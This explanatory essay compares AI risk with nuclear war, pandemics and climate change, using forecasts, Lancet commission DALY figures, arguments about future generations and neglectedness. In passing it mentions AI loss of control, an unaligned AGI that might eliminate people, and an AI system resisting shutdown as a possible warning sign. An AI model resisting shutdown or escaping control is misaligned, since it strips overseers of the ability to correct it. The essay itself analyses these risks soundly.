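AI could also help people prevent or survive other disasters. In January 2020 Moderna designed its COVID-19 vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence, but American regulators didn't authorise it until December because trials took most of the year. Faster design would have saved little time. AI might help more by spotting an outbreak sooner, identifying vaccine candidates that are likely to fail, or speeding up manufacturing. Hersman, Blackwelder and Parachini expect AI to improve both detection and crisis response, but also to help some states and groups develop more sophisticated weapons (*AI Implications for Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Defense Policy and Programs*, 2026).

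AI might make a nuclear crisis easier to manage. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, an article from the British defence institute RUSI, suggests that AI analysts could explore millions of ways a crisis might develop, where human staff examine a handful. People would still make the decision, but the wider search could reveal a peaceful way out that everyone had missed, if leaders had time to consider it.

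AI could help engineers limit climate change by finding better battery materials or balancing a power grid that runs on wind and sun. O'Neill and colleagues report that over 80% of studies present AI's effects on the environment as positive, but most of those studies cover particular problems and leave out effects on the whole economy. For example, a more efficient factory may produce more goods instead of using less energy. A binding limit on emissions would prevent the extra production from cancelling the benefit to the climate.

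If AI would reduce other risks, slowing it down has a cost. Counting only existential risk, a delay is worthwhile when

reduction in AI's own risk > years of delay × yearly risk from other hazards × share of that risk AI would remove

Suppose other hazards carry a risk of 0.1% a year and advanced AI would remove half of it. Each year of delay then adds 0.05 percentage points of risk. If building advanced AI carries a risk of 5%, delaying a year for safety work is worthwhile if the work lowers that risk below 4.95%. If building it carries a risk of only 0.1%, the year of work has to cut that risk by more than half. These numbers are invented, but the example shows why people who agree about the benefits of AI can still disagree about slowing it down.

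A government can slow some kinds of AI more than others. The Federation of American Scientists recommends delaying wide access to abilities that mostly help attackers while strengthening AI for defence. For example, a country might restrict powerful general-purpose agents and still fund software that looks for new viruses in sewage. This is harder when the same model can help both attackers and defenders.

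### A counting example

Suppose the chance of an existential catastrophe this century is 1% from losing control of AI, 2% from an engineered pandemic and 2% from nuclear war. Also suppose that half of the pandemic risk comes from pathogens that someone could make only with AI, and a quarter of the nuclear risk comes from wars that an AI system triggers. These figures are invented, and the example assumes that only one of the catastrophes can happen, to keep the sums simple.

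| Hazard | If AI risk means only loss of control | If AI risk includes AI-enabled pandemics and AI-triggered wars |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 1% | 2.5% |
| Engineered pandemic | 2% | 1% |
| Nuclear war | 2% | 1.5% |
| Total | 5% | 5% |

AI is the smallest risk in the middle column and the largest in the right-hand one, though the total risk is the same in both. Adding the broad figure for AI to the narrow figures for the other hazards gives a total of 6.5%, which counts some disasters twice.

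The broad figure also doesn't measure how much safer a world without AI would be. Benthall's objection applies here, because someone might eventually make the same virus without AI. If half of the AI-enabled pandemics and AI-triggered wars would have happened in some other way, removing AI would lower the total by 1.75 percentage points rather than 2.5. The reduction would be even smaller if AI would have prevented other disasters.

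Two measures can also prevent the same disaster. Either a safeguard in an AI model or a check on DNA orders might stop an AI-enabled pandemic, so supporters of each could claim the full 1%. A funder who adds the two claims will overestimate how much risk the measures would remove. It's more useful to ask how much of the 5% a measure would remove, given what else governments and companies are already doing. The answer is the same whichever column the disaster belongs in.

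### An estimate that splits AI risk in half

*Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too*, an entry in a 2023 essay contest run by the funder Open Philanthropy, attempts the same kind of division with real estimates. It puts the chance of an AI-related existential catastrophe at about 12% if someone develops artificial general intelligence by 2070, with 5.7 percentage points from loss of control and 6.0 from other AI-related catastrophes.

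The calculation starts from Metaculus, a forecasting website. In May 2023 its users gave a 38% chance that at least a tenth of humanity would die within some five-year period before 2100, and a 46% chance that AI would be responsible if this happened. Multiplying these gives about 17%. The essay then divides by 65%, its estimate of the chance of artificial general intelligence by 2070, to get 26%.

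Next comes a tree of 16 scenarios, which differ in how fiercely developers compete, how quickly AI improves, whether one system dominates and whether the AI is aligned. For each scenario, the essay estimates how often a catastrophe would involve loss of control and how often humanity could recover. These are the combined results:

| Kind of AI-related catastrophe | Humanity recovers | Humanity never recovers | Total |
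|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | 3.3% | 5.7% | 9.1% |
| Other | 10.9% | 6.0% | 16.9% |

Loss of control is the rarer kind of catastrophe, but about 63% of cases are permanent, compared with 36% of the others. This fits the argument that recovery is harder when an opponent is still there to prevent it.

The even split is more interesting than the total because it would stay about the same even if the starting figures changed a lot. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI only a 2% chance of killing a tenth of humanity before 2100. Using their figure would lower the essay's total from about 12% to about 1.4%, but the two halves would still be nearly equal. However, the split depends entirely on the essay's guesses about the 16 scenarios, each given as a single number without a range.

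It also depends on how they divided the risks. They counted a war as loss of control if automated military systems escalated it by accident, but put wars that people start deliberately with AI's help in the other half. That half also includes permanent dictatorship and a gradual loss of human values, so not all of its 6.0 points come from pandemics and war.

The essay's main recommendation is that Open Philanthropy should pay more attention to AI-assisted war and disease. One of its suggestions is that nuclear powers stop planning to launch as soon as they detect an attack, which would give leaders more time to discover a false alarm, whether or not AI caused it. One commenter replied that defence against an AI-assisted pandemic would look much like ordinary biosecurity, with early detection, quarantine and fast vaccine production. If so, a health ministry can do much of the necessary work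 without deciding whether the danger counts as an AI risk.

### Arms races and carbon emissions as misalignment

The definition of AI risk also changes if alignment covers states and markets. The foreword to the Global Challenges Foundation's report describes both our patterns of production and consumption and our ability to prevent conflict as "misaligned with a sustainable and safe world".

Whether arms races and carbon emissions fit that description depends on whose interests count. Suppose burning some coal earns a country $100 and causes $200 of damage worldwide, of which 2% falls within its borders. The country's citizens gain $96 and everyone else loses $196. A government that served its own citizens perfectly would burn the coal. Similarly, two governments might be safer if both disarmed, but each would be in danger if it disarmed alone, so they can continue an arms race while faithfully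 protecting their people. Aligning each government with its citizens would solve neither problem, because these governments are misaligned only with humanity as a whole, which has no authority over them.

If the comparison with AI is useful in practice, it should suggest remedies that existing policies lack. Most of the obvious candidates already have counterparts:

| Idea from alignment research | Counterpart in arms control | Counterpart in climate policy |
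|---|---|---|
| Change what the agent gains from its actions | Sanctions for breaking agreements | Carbon taxes, subsidies for clean energy |
| Let outsiders check what it is doing | Inspectors and satellites | Emissions reports and satellites |
| Limit what it can do | Caps on warheads | Caps on emissions |
| Keep the ability to stop or correct it | Hotlines, more time before a launch | Courts and elections |

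Diplomats and climate negotiators have known about these remedies for decades, but governments can refuse or abandon them, as happened with New START. An AI developer can change a model's training without the model's consent, but nobody has that power over the United States or Russia, and calling a state misaligned doesn't change that.

Under an agreed rule, astronomers notify the United Nations when the chance of a large enough asteroid hitting Earth passes 1%. In January 2025 the asteroid 2024 YR4 reached 1.3%, and the UN's space office alerted every member state. The chance peaked at 3.1% and fell to 0.004% within a month. The Global Challenges Foundation notes that no comparable system exists for climate tipping points, such as the collapse of a major ocean current. Governments could also agree on warning signs for AI. Nobody can calculate the probability of an AI takeover the way astronomers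 calculate the probability of an impact, so the trigger would have to be something observable, such as a system that resisted being shut down.

Alignment research might still help arms control by producing AI inspectors that rival governments could trust. Countries often refuse inspections because a human inspector could learn secrets unrelated to the treaty. An AI inspector could examine a military site, report only whether the number of warheads was within the limit, and then have its memory erased. Each government would first need convincing evidence that the other hadn't tampered with the inspector and that it would report honestly. Finding that evidence is a technical problem that alignment researchers already work on.

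## How the choice of measure changes the ranking

Two people can accept the same probabilities and still disagree about which risk is greatest, because they care about different losses. The table compares AI and nuclear war on four measures. It uses only the superforecasters' estimates for the period to 2100 from the 2022 tournament and a guess about how many people would die in a catastrophe that left survivors.

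| Measure | AI | Nuclear war |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of killing at least a tenth of humanity | 2% | 4% |
| Expected deaths, if catastrophes with survivors kill 10% | 45 million | 39 million |
| Expected deaths, if they kill 30% | 72 million | 104 million |
| Chance of extinction | 0.38% | 0.074% |

Nuclear war comes first in two rows and AI in the other two, although the forecasters' opinions are the same throughout.

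### Expected and certain deaths

To get expected deaths, you multiply the probability of a disaster by the number of people it would kill. The Lancet commission that presented its list of 17 threats in October 2026 cites chances of 0.4% and 3% that AI will cause extinction by 2100. With 8.3 billion people alive, those give

0.004 × 8.3 billion ≈ 33 million

0.03 × 8.3 billion = 249 million

If the chance that AI causes human extinction is 0.4%, the expected number of deaths from extinction is about 33 million. That figure is an average over 250 cases. In 249 of them extinction doesn't happen, and in the other everyone dies.

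Deaths from heat are much more predictable. At the recent rate of about 546,000 a year, heat would kill about 40 million people from 2027 to 2100. Suppose a government could prevent either all of these deaths or all risk of extinction from AI. If it compared expected deaths, it would choose heat on the lower AI estimate and AI on the higher one. A government that wanted to be sure of saving someone would choose heat on either estimate, and a government that most wanted to avoid the worst outcome would choose AI.

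Counting deaths also gives the same weight to a death at 90 as to a death at two. Heat kills mostly old and sick people, but extinction would kill people of all ages, so AI looks worse relative to climate change if we count years of life lost instead.

### The Lancet commission's pyramid

The commission counted years, using DALYs. For any disease or disaster,

DALYs = years lost to early death + years of illness × severity

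where severity runs from 0 for perfect health to 1 for a state as bad as death. Someone who dies 30 years early loses 30 DALYs. Someone who lives for ten years with an illness of severity 0.2 loses two.

According to Hindustan Times' *Nuclear war, AI-enabled bioweapons could wipe out humanity by 2100*, the commission sorted hundreds of potential threats into a pyramid with four levels. The top level contains the two that could cause human extinction by 2100, nuclear war and malicious AI. The second contains 15 "major catastrophic threats", each of which could cause more than a billion avoidable disability-adjusted life years (DALYs). They include climate change, conventional war, air pollution, smoking and poor schooling. The third level contains major risks and causes of ill health, and the fourth contains the wider range of threats.

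A threat belongs at the top level because of the worst it could do, and at the second level because of its expected toll. A second-level threat can therefore have a higher expected toll than a top-level one.

Some of the commission's exclusions are debatable. Dockrill (2026) explains in *Experts Identified The Gravest Health Threats Facing Humanity* that it left out asteroids and supervolcanoes because they are so unlikely this century, and mirror bacteria because nobody has made them yet and it was too early to estimate the harm. But the commission's account of malicious AI, as Common Dreams quotes it, includes loss of control to an unaligned artificial general intelligence that might seek to eliminate people, and nobody has made such a system yet either. "Malicious use" is also an odd name for a category that includes unintended disasters.

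AI was added to the list late. IHME (2022), the health statistics institute at the University of Washington, announced the project, and its director co-chairs the commission. The announcement named pandemics, climate change, conflict, changing populations, high body mass and drug-resistant infections. It allowed for other threats that might emerge, but didn't name AI.

### Best case minus worst case

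The commission's headline figures do not measure the total harm from each threat. According to World Health Summit's *Launch of the Findings from the Lancet Commission*, they measure

amenable DALYs = DALYs in a plausible worst case − DALYs in a plausible best case

added up from 2025 to 2100. "Amenable" means that policy could still prevent the loss. A harm that will happen whatever governments do doesn't count at all, however large it is.

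The table gives the figures that news outlets have reported, in billions of DALYs. The ranges come from *Dall'obesità alla guerra nucleare*, an article on the Italian blog beppegrillo.it. Its central figures for the first five threats match those in Europa Press' *Las 17 amenazas catastróficas que decidirán la salud humana antes de 2100* (2026), but a blog is a weaker source than a news agency.

| Threat | Amenable DALYs (billions) | Range |
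|---|---|---|
| Obesity, with poor diet and inactivity | 23.1 | 19.5–26.9 |
| Low educational attainment | 16.1 | 12.2–22.8 |
| Income inequality | 13.8 | 6.5–28.8 |
| Malicious AI | 10.4 | 0–15.6 |
| Nuclear conflict | 9.35 | 0–24.5 |
| Poor mental health | 9.35 | 6.3–13 |
| Unhealthy ageing | 8.3 | 6.4–10.6 |
| Climate change | 1.89 | None reported |

CNN wrote that the figures for AI and obesity are about the same, but Europa Press, Dockrill and Anderson all put obesity at about 23 billion, more than twice the figure for AI. CNN may have used a narrower definition of obesity, since the larger figure includes poor diet and lack of exercise.

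The gap between AI and nuclear war is far too small to support a ranking. The figures differ by only about 11%, their ranges overlap almost completely, and the upper end for nuclear war is well above the one for AI. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 nevertheless headlined its story *《柳叶刀》警告 ：AI比核武器更可能毁灭人类* (2026), or "The Lancet warns: AI is more likely than nuclear weapons to destroy humanity", although the figures aren't probabilities of extinction. According to CNN, an editorial in The Lancet said that the commission didn't aim to rank the threats.

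Climate change comes last in the table partly because of what the commission counted. It compared about 1.8°C of warming with 4.4°C and included harms that scientists can already measure, such as those from extreme heat and air pollution. Europa Press notes that the commission left out displacement, drought and effects on mental health, as well as everything after 2100. For AI, the commission had to rely on opinions about a catastrophe that has never happened. The climate figure therefore excludes the kind of hard-to-measure harm that makes up almost all of the AI figure. However, the worst case of 4.4°C is well above current projections, which raises the climate figure.

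A threat can also be very likely and still look small on this scale. *Burden of disease scenarios for 204 countries and territories, 2022–2050* cites an estimate of a 2–3% chance each year of a pandemic at least as bad as COVID-19, which comes to 78–90% over 75 years. Another COVID-19 would cause about half a billion DALYs, roughly a twentieth of the figure for AI, although AI may well cause no global catastrophe.

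DALYs also limit how bad extinction can be. If everyone died tomorrow and lost 50 healthy years on average, the loss would be 415 billion DALYs. Dockrill reports that the commission expects ordinary disease and injury to cause the loss of 246 billion DALYs between now and 2100. On this measure, extinction would be less than twice as bad as the ordinary disease and injury expected this century.

The ranking also depends on where you live. Obesity comes first in 154 of the 204 countries and territories, according to beppegrillo.it. Sub-Saharan Africa bears about two-thirds of the avoidable loss from poor schooling and nearly a third of the loss from nuclear war, although no country there has nuclear weapons. A health minister in Malawi could reasonably put schools first and still want other governments to put arms control first.

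### Where the AI probabilities came from

Anderson traces the commission's estimates of 0.4% and 3% to the 2022 tournament, and they match the median forecasts of its superforecasters and specialists, respectively. The forecasts were almost four years old when the commission published them.

The probabilities in the commission's Lancet report come from the same people as the tournament's, so the report is not independent evidence about how likely AI is to cause extinction. The forecasts cover extinction from AI in general, so they don't measure how much of the danger comes from malicious use.

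It's unclear whether newer forecasts would raise or lower the figure. AI has improved faster than the forecasters expected, which might raise it, but the 2025 laboratory trial with novices might lower it. The commission has recommended a permanent monitor of global threats, which CSIS's *Dr. Chris Murray, IHME* describes as a rolling annual review. That review would be a good opportunity to replace the 2022 numbers.

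### Future generations

The commission stopped counting at 2100. Philosophers who count further ahead usually start from a comparison that Derek Parfit made at the end of *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He imagined three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit thought the step from 99% to 100% was a far bigger loss than the step from peace to 99%, though most people think the opposite. His reason was that civilisation is only a few thousand years old and the Earth may remain habitable for another billion years, a future that survivors of the 99% war could still have.

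In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom put numbers on the idea. If a billion people can live on Earth at a time, for a billion years, and each lives for a century, the total is

1,000,000,000 × 1,000,000,000 / 100 = 10^16 lives

Lowering the chance of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point would then save 10^8, or 100 million, lives on average.

With this measure, only the last row of the first table matters. A 4% chance that nuclear war kills 830 million people comes to 33 million expected deaths, while a 0.074% chance that it causes extinction comes to more than seven trillion lost lives. AI leads nuclear war by about five to one, the ratio of their extinction estimates. Climate change falls far behind unless warming makes extinction from some other cause more likely.

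Concern for future generations doesn't automatically make AI the top priority. In *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (2017), Millett and Snyder-Beattie used the same reasoning to argue for work on reducing the risk from biological weapons. They found that efforts to prevent extinction from engineered diseases can be better value than ordinary biosecurity projects, even on conservative estimates.

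Some people reject the first step because they think we can't wrong someone by failing to create them, so the trillions who would never be born don't count as victims. Extinction would still be terrible for the people it killed, and it would end every project they hoped others would continue. But on this view the ranking is close to the one by expected deaths, which puts AI and nuclear war about level.

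### Thorstad's objections

David Thorstad, the philosopher who disputed the counting argument for power-seeking AI, accepts for the sake of argument that future people count. He thinks the calculations still go wrong. In *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023) he points out that saving humanity this century doesn't save it from the next one. Let x be the risk of extinction this century and r the risk in each later century. The number of centuries that humanity can expect to complete is then

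(1 − x) / r

If the risk is 20% in this century and in every later one, the expected number of centuries humanity survives is four. Removing all of this century's risk raises it to five. If the risk is 1% per century, removing this century's risk raises the number from 99 to 100. The gain is one century in both cases. With ten billion people, that might be worth ten billion lives, which is enormous but only a millionth of 10^16.

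The formula also implies that reducing this century's risk gains less if later centuries are more dangerous, because something else is then more likely to destroy humanity soon afterwards. Cutting this century's risk by one percentage point gains a century if later risk is 1% a century, but only a twentieth of a century if it is 20%.

People who disagree often say that we live in an unusually dangerous period, and that the risk will fall steeply if we get through it. If r dropped to 0.01%, cutting this century's risk by one percentage point would gain 100 centuries. Thorstad replies that the drop has to be very large and last a very long time, and that the reasons people give for expecting it are weak. Some of those who rank AI first expect it because they think a superintelligence with good goals could protect humanity from everything else. But a critic who doubts that anyone will build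 such a system has no reason to accept this argument.

In *Three Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk* (2024), Thorstad also objects that figures like Bostrom's depend on an unstated assumption of progress in every future century. To have even one chance in 100 million of lasting a billion years, or ten million centuries, humanity would have to keep existential risk below about two in a million in every century. Such calculations also tend to assume that the population stays large. According to beppegrillo.it, the commission expects the world's population to peak at about 9.5 billion in 2064 and then fall. If it kept falling for centuries, there would be far fewer future people to protect.

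These objections are strong against the claim that extinction outweighs everything else by a factor of millions, but much weaker against giving extinction some extra weight, since even one more century of human life is worth more than all the lives in the expected-deaths calculation. They also apply equally to every extinction risk, so they make both AI and nuclear war less important compared with disease, poverty and heat, without moving AI below nuclear war.

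### The next dollar and the next researcher

Knowing which risk is greatest doesn't settle what to fund. Grantmakers in the effective altruism movement usually consider three things: how large a problem is, how neglected it is, and how tractable it is, meaning how much progress more work would bring. With DALYs the comparison is

cost per DALY = money spent / (amenable DALYs × share of them the money saves)

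Suppose, using invented costs, that preventing 1% of the avoidable loss from obesity would take $100 billion, and preventing 1% of the loss from malicious AI would take $1 billion. The obesity work would prevent the loss of 231 million DALYs at about $430 each, and the AI work 104 million at less than $10 each. AI would be the much better buy, even though the commission's figure for AI is less than half its figure for obesity. But if the AI work had only a 1% chance of succeeding, its expected cost would rise to about $960 per DALY, and the money should go to obesity.

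Reliable spending figures exist for only some of these fields, and they measure different things. The Climate Policy Initiative, a research organisation, counted about $1.9 trillion of public and private climate investment in 2023, much of it in wind farms and electric cars bought for commercial or practical reasons. For pandemics, the World Health Organization and the World Bank estimated in 2022 that adequate preparation would cost about $31 billion a year, including at least $10.5 billion in new international funding.

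The nine nuclear-armed states spent about $100 billion on nuclear weapons in 2024, according to the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons. Spending on preventing nuclear war is hard to measure, partly because supporters of deterrence would count the weapons themselves. Private money for reducing nuclear risk is scarce. The MacArthur Foundation, which had been one of the largest donors, decided in 2021 to leave the field.

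The most useful measure of AI safety work is the number of people doing it. Stephen McAleese, who writes on LessWrong, estimated that about 1,100 people worked on AI safety full time in 2025, about 600 of them on technical research. If each cost $300,000 a year, the total would be $330 million, less than 0.02% of the climate figure. The true total is probably higher, because AI companies don't publish what they spend on making their own models safe, and the field has probably grown since.

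AI safety therefore looks very neglected, but a funder also needs some reason to think the work will help. Arms control has a good record, since the number of nuclear warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in 1986 to about 12,000 now. Alignment research has no comparable success, and Hubinger says that his company has no plan yet for superintelligence. That could mean the field badly needs more people, or that more people wouldn't help much. Experiments on today's models are cheap and quick, though, so a funder can find out sooner than with most research whether the money is achieving anything.

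The ranking also depends on the size of the budget. A foundation with $10 million could pay for about 33 more AI safety researchers for a year, an increase of 3%, whereas the same sum would make no visible difference to climate investment. A government with $10 billion couldn't spend it all on alignment, because there aren't enough trained people to hire. It would have to spend most of the money on large projects such as vaccine factories and power lines. For an individual choosing a career, existing skills matter too, since a virologist or diplomat who retrained as a machine learning researcher would give up expertise that the other fields need.
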